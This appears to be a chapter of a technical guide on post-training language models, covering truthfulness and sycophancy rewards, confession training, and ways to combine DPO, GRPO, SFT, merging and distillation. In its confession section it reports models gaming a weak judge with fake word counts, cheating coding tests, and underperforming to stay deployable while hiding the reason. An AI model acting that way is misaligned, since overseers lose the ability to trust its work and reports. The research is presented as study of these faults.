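A targeted reward can also be used alone in a short, separate training stage, with the KL penalty to help preserve the model's other behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) uses such a stage to reduce false statements. An answer gets a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

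They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and kept those that called for factual answers. Before training, they stored up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt and dropped any prompt with fewer than three. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked the whole answer against them at once. This was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately.

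The alternative, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and scores it by the share that the documents support. A model can raise this score without correcting any errors. If nine of ten claims are true, the score is 0.9, and adding ten obviously true claims raises it to 0.95. The yes-or-no reward stays at 0 as long as the answer contains the false claim. Chen and colleagues found that VeriScore encouraged irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements.

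Their comparison used Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the share of false claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers among short ones. The last column averages the scores on AlpacaEval, the chat test, and nine other tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
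| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, yes-or-no reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

DPO reduced false claims much less than GRPO with the yes-or-no reward, but the two runs differed in scoring as well as training method. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to choose the DPO pairs from eight answers written by the original model. GRPO with VeriScore is therefore a fairer comparison, and it reduced false claims by 21 points, compared with 8.5 for DPO. Most of the improvement on long answers therefore seems to come from sampling and scoring new answers throughout training. Changing to the yes-or-no reward reduced false claims by only another three points, but it avoided the large drop in chat quality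 and prevented many more wrong short answers.

The model avoided many of those short errors by declining to answer. On PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects, it declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions. When Chen and colleagues required an answer every time, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not removed the knowledge.

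It also became more selective in long answers. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. In the biographies that Gu and colleagues tested after Mask-DPO, by contrast, the number of true facts fell by more than a quarter. The models and checkers differ, so the comparison is rough.

The model can exploit the yes-or-no reward too, by making fewer claims so that it has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim is true 90% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims gets the reward 35% of the time and one with two claims gets it 81% of the time. An answer of "I don't know" always gets it. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from saying almost nothing. In one test with a KL coefficient of 0.001, answers became short and uninformative. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

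An all-or-nothing score also gives GRPO little training signal when errors are common. If each of an answer's ten claims is true 70% of the time, fewer than 3% of answers earn the reward, and in about 63% of groups of 16, no answer earns it. A graded score would still distinguish the better answers in those groups.

The benefit came from combining a check of the whole answer with a yes-or-no reward. When Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, chat quality still declined. Having the whole-answer checker score from 0 to 10 also caused problems, because the model learned to write in styles that the checker preferred.

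The evidence on side effects is encouraging but not independent of the training, because Chen and colleagues reported results on the same ten skill tests they used to decide when to stop training. They stopped a run if any score fell by more than 10%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average score fell from 58.7 to 58.2, while false claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%.

### Scoring sycophancy

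A scorer can't check for flattery by comparing the answer with documents, so it has to judge the answer itself. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it used conversations representative of those in ChatGPT, scored each of the model's responses for how sycophantic it was, and used the score as a reward in training.

As with consistency training, the reward should not discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right, so the scorer's test examples need to include them as well as users who are wrong. Other rewards can counteract the sycophancy score. OpenAI believes a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to sycophancy in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

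### Rewarding an honest confession

When a reward for the answer is easy to game, a developer can keep it and train the model to report what it did. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains OpenAI's work on this method, first published in 2025. After answering, the model is asked for a confession, in which it lists what a good answer had to do, whether its answer did each thing, and any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the answer.

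The reward for honesty must be kept separate from the reward for the answer. Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task and earned 1 point for its answer. An honest confession earns another point, for a total of 2. The judge accepts a denial half the time, so denying earns 0.5 points on average, for a total of 1.5. If the developer took away the answer's point whenever the model admitted cheating, confessing would total 1 and denying would still total 1.5, so training would favour lying.

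Barak and colleagues expect confessions to be harder to game because admitting a fault is usually easier than hiding it. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating is more likely to earn the reward for the answer. But the model can easily show how it tricked the tests, and the judge can easily check the admission. Confessing honestly earns more reward on average as long as the judge is more likely to accept an honest confession than a false one.

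They tested this by using a deliberately weak judge to score both the answer and the confession. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions, which the same judge scored, eventually rose to nearly 100%.

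In later tests on behaviours outside the training data, the trained model was more likely to say that its bad behaviour had broken a particular requirement. Training had little effect when the model had behaved well. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

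Confessions target concealment and do not fix the original fault. Barak and colleagues note that a model may confess only to problems it has been asked about, and that it confesses less reliably when it misbehaves out of confusion than when it does so on purpose. The judge does not need a known correct answer, so a developer can add confessions to all of the model's reinforcement learning, not only to special safety exercises.

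### A personality reward that spread

A reward can also change behaviour in conversations where it never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. A system prompt told the model to be playful and enthusiastic, and the reward was supposed to encourage that style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

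The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, creature words became more common without the prompt by nearly the same proportion as with it. The same weights produce both kinds of response, and nothing in the reward discouraged the words when the prompt was absent. Reusing the model's outputs as training data could then reinforce the pattern. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

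This is a well-documented case of a reward's effect spreading beyond its setting, though the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The parallel rise during training suggests that the effect spread directly between prompts. OpenAI does not report a comparison run without the reward, so it is unclear from its data how much of the later increase came from this spread and how much from reused outputs.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid those words. A developer who rewards a style under one prompt can look for the same problem earlier by sampling answers without that prompt throughout training. Counting unusual words in those samples would have revealed this habit, but only if someone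 had compared the counts with those from an earlier model.

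## Ordering the stages and joining the objectives

A developer may have three objectives: DPO on preference pairs, GRPO with checkable rewards, and a targeted objective for a fault that neither fixes. The developer can train on them one after another, add them together in one weighted loss, or alternate between them from batch to batch. Another option is to train a separate copy of the model on each objective and combine the copies at the end.

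### Successive stages

Successive stages are easy to build because each has its own data, loss and learning rate. They also make faults easier to trace, since the developer can measure a fault's rate after every stage. The main risk is that a later stage undoes an earlier stage's improvements, because its loss may have no term that preserves them.

The Allen Institute for AI trained its models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describe training that ends with distillation instead, in which a student model learns to match the token probabilities of teacher models.

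| Model | Stages in order | Training signal in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Checkable rewards |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Checkable rewards and a judge's scores |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Checkable rewards, with a loop penalty early on |
| Jais 3 | SFT, FTPO, RLVR | Checkable rewards |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT, specialist teachers, distillation | Teachers' token probabilities |
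| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialist teachers, distillation | Teachers' token probabilities |
| Micius-Flash | SFT, distillation from four teachers | Teachers' token probabilities |

Developers disagree on where DPO belongs in training. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models with DPO before GRPO, while Meta trained Llama 4 with online reinforcement learning and then used a light DPO stage to address remaining quality problems. NVIDIA tested a DPO stage for Nemotron 3 Nano but left it out.

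A published order of stages is weak evidence that the order is good. The OLMo 2 and LFM2.5 reports give results after each stage, which show what a stage added in its position but not what it would have added elsewhere in the order. *Olmo 3* is more informative because it also reports results for a model trained without one of the stages.

### DPO before RLVR in Olmo 3

The Olmo team ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, starting once from the SFT version and once from the version also trained with DPO. The average below covers ten tests. LiveCodeBench tests coding.

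| Training | Average | GPQA | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 45.8 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 42.7 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 50.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Including DPO raised the final average by 2.2 points. A third of that gain comes from GPQA, one of the noisiest tests in the suite, and without GPQA the gain is 1.6 points. The scores also come from a single evaluation run. After reinforcement learning, the SFT version scored 0.5 points higher than the DPO version on IFEval and 0.2 higher on a set of logic puzzles, although *Olmo 3* states that the SFT version never overtook the DPO version. Differences that small are probably noise, so DPO seems to have helped on most tests and made no difference on a few.

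RLVR reversed some of DPO's effects. DPO lowered the IFEval score by 2.0 points, and RLVR, which rewarded the model for following precise instructions, then raised it by 6.4. DPO also raised the LiveCodeBench score by 7.3 points, but RLVR then lowered it by 1.7.

The experiment shows that adding DPO before RLVR helped this model, but not that DPO should come first, because no run put RLVR before DPO. The first full RLVR run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days, and the team writes that the cost of such runs kept it from testing every choice of data and algorithm.

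DPO may have helped by giving RLVR more correct answers to reinforce. The team measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is right, on AIME problems. The DPO version scored higher for every K up to 32, even though its outputs were less random. If DPO raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the share of GRPO's 16-answer groups with at least one correct answer rises from 15% to 56%.

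The pairs were unusual because neither answer came from the model being trained. For each prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. On a development version, further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on all ten tests. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weaker ones, raised the average to 72.9. The model could still learn from the difference between good and bad answers, even though imitating the good ones no longer helped.

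Olmo succeeded with other models' answers, whereas in Mask-DPO and *Meta-SecAlign* the model's own answers worked better. But Olmo's pairs were meant to improve reasoning in general, while a pair aimed at one fault has to contain a fault that the model in training actually commits.

### When a later stage undoes an earlier one

A long final stage can erase the gains from an earlier one, as it did in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The model's score on AlpacaEval, the chat test, rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO. It then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of RLVR and back to 69.1 after 2,300. Over the same period, the score on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, rose from 34.4 to 68.1. The training included chat prompts scored by a judge, but this did not preserve the chat gain. The team had also dropped the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model near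 its DPO version.

This is a reason to put a targeted objective late in training, where Llama 4 put its light DPO stage. The reason is stronger if the main method causes the fault. Yin and colleagues found that GRPO training with tools made invented tool calls far more common, and a fix applied beforehand would have had to survive that training.

Removing loops before RLVR saves computing power, because a looping answer runs to the output limit. In Olmo's RLVR runs, generating answers took about 5 times as much computing power as the training updates for the larger model and 14 times as much for the smaller one. This fits where *Jais 3* places FTPO. RLVR can also repair some of the damage from an earlier fix, as it did with IFEval, but the side effects of a final stage remain in the model. Wherever the fix goes, the developer needs to measure the fault's rate again after all training is finished.

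### How close GRPO is to DPO

Whether DPO and GRPO can share one loss depends partly on how different they really are. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is secretly a form of DPO. Suppose each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0 and a share $\hat p$ of the answers in a group are correct. Without clipping or the KL penalty, the GRPO gradient simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}\big),$$

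where $\bar g_+$ is the average direction that makes the correct answers more probable and $\bar g_-$ the same for the wrong ones. In a group of two with one correct answer, the advantages are +1 and −1 and the factor in front is 0.5. For a single preference pair, the DPO gradient pushes the model in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(g_c - g_r\big).$$

Both methods therefore raise the probability of one answer and lower that of another. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result for groups of any size, again with rewards of 0 or 1 and no clipping. The two gradients differ only in their positive weights.

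DPO and GRPO push the model in the same basic direction but can produce quite different models, partly because they weight pairs differently. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while GRPO's factor stays at 0.5 for every mixed pair, however far the model has moved. GRPO's push ends only when the model stops producing one of the two kinds of answer. GRPO also averages over an answer's tokens, which standard DPO does not, and it compares fresh answers, while DPO compares stored ones.

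Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training three models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with groups of two and groups of 16. The groups of two used an eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time, and Wu and colleagues report that they kept 98.1% of the performance. But the models could already solve many of the problems before training, so this figure overstates how much of the improvement the small groups kept. The average of all the reported mean accuracies was 22.4% before training, 38.3% with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of 16. Groups of two therefore kept about 94% of the improvement, which is still impressive for so much less computation, though they scored lower than groups of 16 in 19 of the 25 comparisons.

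The experiment is better evidence for using small groups than for the claim in the paper's title. Wu and colleagues did not train any model with DPO, so the results don't show that DPO would have matched either version of GRPO. Group size was also not the only change, because each update with small groups covered 256 prompts instead of 32 and used a learning rate eight times as high.

The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two for problems that the model solves 30% to 70% of the time, and larger groups for hard problems, because both answers in a group of two would usually be wrong. Wu and colleagues address this concern by arguing that many small groups are as likely to include a correct answer as a few large ones if the total number of answers is the same.

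The same reasoning applies only partly to a rare fault. If 1% of answers have the fault, the chance that at least one group contains both faulty and clean answers is about 15%, whether 16 answers form one group or eight groups of two. But a single faulty answer among clean ones has an advantage of −3.87 in a group of 16 and only −1 in a group of two. For the same 16 answers, groups of two therefore push against the fault about a quarter as hard, unless the developer raises the learning rate or the penalty's weight.

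Because DPO and GRPO share a form, nothing in their formulas prevents combining them. They conflict when DPO's stored pairs and GRPO's reward rank answers differently, for example when the pairs favour detailed answers and the reward favours short ones. If both rank answers the same way, the GRPO signal already contains much of what DPO would teach. DPO then mainly adds comparisons that the model would not generate by itself, such as Olmo 3's pairs from two other models.

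### One weighted loss

A weighted loss applies every objective at every step, so no later stage can undo the effect of an objective by training without it. It also needs only one training run. However, the objectives can require conflicting updates to the same model parameters.

Suppose the gradients of a main loss and a targeted loss have lengths of 1 and 2 and a dot product of −1.2, so they point partly in opposite directions. A small step of size $\eta$ on the plain sum changes the main loss by $-\eta(1 - 1.2) = +0.2\eta$ and the targeted loss by $-\eta(4 - 1.2) = -2.8\eta$. The fault improves while the main behaviour gets worse, even though the total loss falls. With a weight of 0.5 on the targeted loss, the changes are $-0.4\eta$ and $-0.8\eta$, so both improve. A suitable weight can resolve a mild conflict like this one, but the right value changes as the gradients change during training.

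The InternVL models, which process images as well as text, use a weighted loss called Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}.$$

The preference term is the DPO loss, and the generation term is SFT on the chosen answer. The quality term judges each answer separately, as good or bad in itself. With $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, it is

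$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\ell_c - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - \beta\ell_r),$$

where the baseline $\delta$ is a running average of recent values of $\beta\ell$. In InternVL3.5, this offline stage comes before online reinforcement learning.

The quality term rewards the chosen answer for rising above a baseline $\delta$, but this discourages likelihood displacement only weakly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the pair from earlier with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has a quality loss of 1.15, and the displaced pair with −1 and −6 has a slightly higher loss of 1.18. If most answers lose probability during training, the baseline falls with them. Once $\delta$ equals each pair's own average, both pairs have the same loss of 1.15. Keeping chosen answers probable therefore depends mostly on the generation term.

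The SFT term is safe only if the chosen answers are worth imitating, which they were not in the Olmo experiment. The team did not try the sum of SFT and DPO, but it would have included SFT on those answers, which was harmful by itself. A developer can check for this problem with a short SFT run on the chosen answers before using them in a combined loss.

The DPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library accepts a list of losses with a weight for each, so a developer can combine preference, quality and generation terms in a weighted sum without writing new training code. Adding GRPO to the same sum is harder because GRPO can't train on the stored pairs that DPO uses.

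A developer using reinforcement learning can mix prompts instead of losses, giving each prompt its own scorer and combining the results in one update. When the Olmo team trained only on prompts for precise instruction following, IFEval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. Adding mathematics, coding and chat prompts gave similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high. In preliminary experiments with the non-reasoning Olmo model, training on mathematics first and then on a mixture of other tasks gave worse results than training on everything together. Both findings support joint training over separate stages within reinforcement learning, at least for tasks with their own prompts.

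### Alternating batches

Alternation keeps the losses separate but switches between them often, so neither goes unused for long. *LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos et al., 2025) used it to address a narrow fault in a model that writes wrong options for mathematics tests. Given a question and a description of a student's mistake, the model should write the answer that mistake produces. For example, a student asked for 130% of 40 who calculates 13% instead gets 5.2, but a model trained with SFT wrote 12.

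To build preference pairs, they had the model write several options for each mistake and treated any that differed from the teacher's option as rejected. DPO on these pairs reduced the fault, but the model's writing got worse after a few passes over the data. When they trained the model on the reverse task, describing the mistake behind a wrong option, its descriptions grew long and confused.

To fix this, they alternate between SFT and DPO, switching either every batch or every epoch (a full pass over the data). The SFT steps bring the model back to the teachers' style, and the DPO steps train it against inconsistency. They compared this with the summed loss and with DPO-Positive, which penalizes a drop in the chosen answer's probability. The table gives accuracy on both tasks when training on pairs from the teachers' own material and on pairs mined from the model's mistakes.

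| Training | Options, teachers' pairs | Options, mined pairs | Descriptions, teachers' pairs | Descriptions, mined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 47.7% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 47.8% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 49.4% |
| Sum of DPO and SFT | 49.1% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| Alternating by batch | 49.7% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Alternating by epoch | 51.4% | 51.6% | 57.0% | 56.6% |

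Alternating the objectives beat summing them in every column. The results for options are more reliable than those for descriptions, because a program checked the options for an exact match. On options, switching by epoch had an advantage of about two points. GPT-4o-mini judged the descriptions, and its agreement with two human annotators ranged from low to moderate.

Parikh and colleagues argue that the sum does worse because the two losses produce conflicting gradients. They cite work on training with several tasks to support this, but don't measure the conflict in their main results. Conflict also doesn't fully explain the difference. With a small learning rate, a step on SFT followed by a step on DPO changes the weights almost exactly as one step on their sum does, so any conflict in the sum is also present across the two steps.

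Other differences between alternating the losses and summing them could explain the gain. With the same number of batches, alternation gives DPO half as many updates, and Parikh and colleagues had already found that too much DPO harms the model. Training on one loss for a whole epoch also changes the model considerably before the next loss is applied, which does not happen with a sum. Parikh and colleagues also mined new pairs after every epoch, but alternation helped with the teachers' pairs too, and those stayed fixed. Comparing alternation with a shorter DPO run, and with several weights for the SFT term, would separate these explanations.

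The test covers one 7-billion-parameter model and 1,434 questions for children aged 10 to 13, so it doesn't establish that alternation is generally better. It is still a good reason to try alternation when a summed loss works less well than hoped, since switching losses by epoch needs very little new code.

### Merging separate models

Training a separate copy of the model on each objective keeps the objectives from conflicting during training. The copies can then be merged, most simply by averaging their weights. Olmo 3's SFT model was a weighted average of two versions trained with different learning rates, and Liquid AI merged several training branches for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking.

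Merging takes very little compute, so the developer can try many proportions without training again. But averaging weakens each change. Suppose a loop fix raised a sensible token's logit from 3 below that of the token that starts a loop to 2 above it. If the gap changes in proportion to the weights, an equal average of the fixed and unfixed copies puts the sensible token 0.5 below, and the loop token is again more probable, by a factor of about 1.6. Real networks don't respond in proportion, so this estimate is rough. Adding the full change from each copy avoids the weakening, but changes to the same weights can then interfere. A low fault rate in the fixed copy doesn't guarantee a low rate in the merged model, so the developer has to measure the fault again after merging.

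### Distilling several teachers into one student

Distillation combines behaviour by training on outputs instead of averaging weights. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* presents multi-teacher on-policy distillation as an alternative both to merging and to collecting a fixed set of specialist models' answers. Developers train specialist teachers, for example for mathematics, coding and tool use, each with its own rewards. The student then writes answers, and for each answer one teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position. The student's loss measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's.

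Having a teacher model score each token of the student's answers solves the problem of coarse credit in GRPO. A teacher that doesn't loop assigns a low probability to the token that starts a loop and can do so without penalizing the sensible tokens before it. Because the student writes the answers, the correction also applies to mistakes the student actually makes.

*Micius-Flash* gives an exact version of the loss. It keeps the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, $S$, and combines all the others into one category:

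$$\ell_t = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + (1 - m_T)\log\frac{1-m_T}{1-m_S}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $m_T$ and $m_S$ are the totals that each assigns to those 32 tokens. Suppose only two tokens are listed, and the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.3 while the student gives each 0.3. The remaining probability is 0.1 for the teacher and 0.4 for the student, so the loss is $0.6\ln 2 + 0 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.28$. The last term limits the total probability the student puts on unlisted tokens but not how it is divided among them, so one bad token could hold all of it. Solar Open 2 avoids this gap by comparing the full vocabulary, which takes more computation.

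*MOPD* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, matched or exceeded the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, the researchers replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with different output habits. With the loss that compares the teacher's top tokens, training collapsed around step 18, and two benchmark scores fell from 51.8 and 64.8 to below 1. A variant based on policy gradients did not collapse but still lost 6 and 14 points on the same benchmarks. A good teacher therefore seems to need a common origin with the student.

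How far distillation has replaced mixed objectives varies from one developer to another. In Solar Open 2, the distance from the teacher is the entire loss of the combining stage, and each prompt goes to exactly one of the twelve teachers. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses more than ten teachers and compares the full vocabulary, while Xiaomi's method can mix the teachers' signal with rewards for the final result. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the formula for Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5:

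$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A^{\text{OPD}}_{i,t} + \alpha\,\hat A^{\text{ORM}}_{i,t},$$

where the first term comes from the teacher and the second from an outcome reward. This is a weighted sum again, applied after the specialists have done most of the work.

The second term matters when the teacher shares the student's fault. Suppose the student gives a loop-starting token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8. If the teacher's signal is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, it is +0.47, and pure distillation makes the loop more likely. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an outcome advantage of −1, the total is −0.03, which removes the push towards looping. If the loss contains only distillation, any targeted work has to be done on the teachers first.

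MiMo-V2.5 also includes a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, for prompts on which the other teachers would push the student towards unfamiliar outputs. This copy serves the same purpose as an anchor term. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation as a way to preserve behaviour across stages as well as to compress large models into small ones.

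A developer could use the same system to fix a single fault by training one teacher that lacks the fault and sending it the prompts that provoke the fault. This takes two training runs, and the teacher must stay in memory throughout the second. A short DPO or FTPO stage takes one run, so distillation makes sense mainly for developers who already train several specialists.

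## Choosing weights, data shares and stopping points

However developers combine objectives, they still have to choose the weight on the targeted loss, the share of the data aimed at the fault, and when to stop training. Published recipes give values for these, but a value that worked in one recipe can be far too high or too low in another.

### Why a weight does not measure importance

A loss's influence on training depends on its gradient as well as its weight, and gradients differ greatly in size. In NVIDIA's loss for invented tool calls, the DPO term had a weight of 1.0 and the SFT term 0.2, but DPO didn't necessarily have five times as much influence. DPO's loss starts at 0.693 whatever the value of $\beta$, but the initial size of its gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability is 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.25 with $\beta = 0.5$. Computing a loss with base-2 logarithms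 instead of natural ones also makes its gradient 1.44 times as large, so it would need a smaller weight to keep the training the same.

The balance also shifts during training. Suppose a developer adds an unlikelihood term, $-0.5\ln(1-p)$, to DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, where $p$ is the probability of a token that starts a loop. The term pushes that token's logit down with a strength of $0.5p$. For a preference pair whose answers are single tokens, DPO pushes the chosen token's logit up with a strength of $0.1\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$.

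| Point in training | DPO margin | DPO's push | Loop token's probability | Targeted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.050 | 90% | 0.450 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.038 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Late | 1 | 0.027 | 1% | 0.005 |

The weight stays at 0.5 throughout, but the targeted term's push falls from nine times DPO's to less than a fifth of it. The targeted term fades here as the fault disappears, which is often what a developer wants. An SFT term's push stays constant, so its influence relative to DPO's grows during training.

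### Sweeping a weight

The usual way to choose a weight is a sweep. The developer trains the model with several values and scores each run on the fault and on a set of skills that the model should retain. Before looking at the results, the developer sets a limit on how much skill a run may lose. Runs that break the limit are out, and the one with the lowest fault rate among the rest wins. Here are four hypothetical runs against looping, with a limit of one point on each skill:

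| Weight | Looping answers | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No targeted loss | 10.0% | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 70.5 | 57.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 68.0 | 55.0 |

The runs with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 both lose more than a point on tool use, so the developer discards them and picks 0.1. A limit on the average of the two scores would have allowed 0.2, because the gain in mathematics offsets part of the loss in tool use, so the average falls by only 0.8 points.

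Checking a limit this tight requires a large test set. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a measured drop of one point could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 10,000 questions. The winning run's measured fault rate will also tend to be lower than its true rate, because runs are selected partly by luck, so the final figure should come from new prompts.

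Trying every combination of five values for three weights takes 125 runs, which is presumably why published sweeps are small and usually change one setting at a time. Liu and colleagues tried several weights on their length reward, Quazim0t0 tried three tether weights, and Paech and colleagues varied FTPO's margin and tether separately. Reports on large released models mostly state a value and the purpose of the term, as Meta does for Llama 3's SFT weight of 0.2 and NVIDIA does for its three weights. These teams may have run sweeps they didn't publish, so readers can't tell how much of the choice was judgement.

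According to *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025), practitioners similarly choose data shares either by rules of thumb or by large comparisons that become impractical as the number of datasets grows. A published coefficient is therefore a sensible starting value for a sweep, but weak evidence that the value is best, even for the model it came from.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

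A developer can also state an acceptable level of the fault and let training find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for harmful answers. Their annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each answer as safe or harmful. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. The training problem is

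$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0,$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant $d$. Raising $d$ makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for problems with constraints, turns the limit into a penalty with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

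Training alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$, which rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model respects it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, updates the multiplier by

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

with a moving average of recent costs as the estimate of $J_C$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the average cost is 2 above the limit. The multiplier rises to 1.22 and, if the cost doesn't change, to 1.56. If the cost then falls to 1 below the limit, the multiplier drops to 1.33.

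*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined loss by $1 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the cost term, so a large $\lambda$ changes the balance between the goals without making the updates larger. At $\lambda = 1.56$, the cost term has 61% of the total weight.

To apply this to looping, a developer could give each looped answer a cost of 1 and every other answer 0, and set $d = -0.02$. The limit then allows at most 2% of answers to loop, which is much easier to interpret than a weight of 0.3. But the developer still has to choose $\alpha$ and a starting value for $\lambda$. If the model can't reduce its looping rate to 2%, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the penalty far outweighs the main objective.

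The limit also applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues chose to limit the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer is safe. With a graded cost, many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. A cost of 0 or 1 avoids this problem because its average is the fault rate.

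Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. They report that people judged it more helpful and less harmful afterwards, and that their method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weight on the two scores did.

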